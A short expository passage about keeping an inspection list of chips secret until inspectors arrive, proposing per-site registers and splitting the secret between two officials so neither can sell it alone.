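None of this reveals a leak, because every later check will still come out right if an official sells the list on Monday night. The best protection is for nobody to know the list until the team needs it. Each site has its own register, so the inspectors don't need to know which chips they will examine until they arrive. Two officials could each carry half of the secret in a sealed envelope and combine the halves at the gate, so that neither could sell the list alone.
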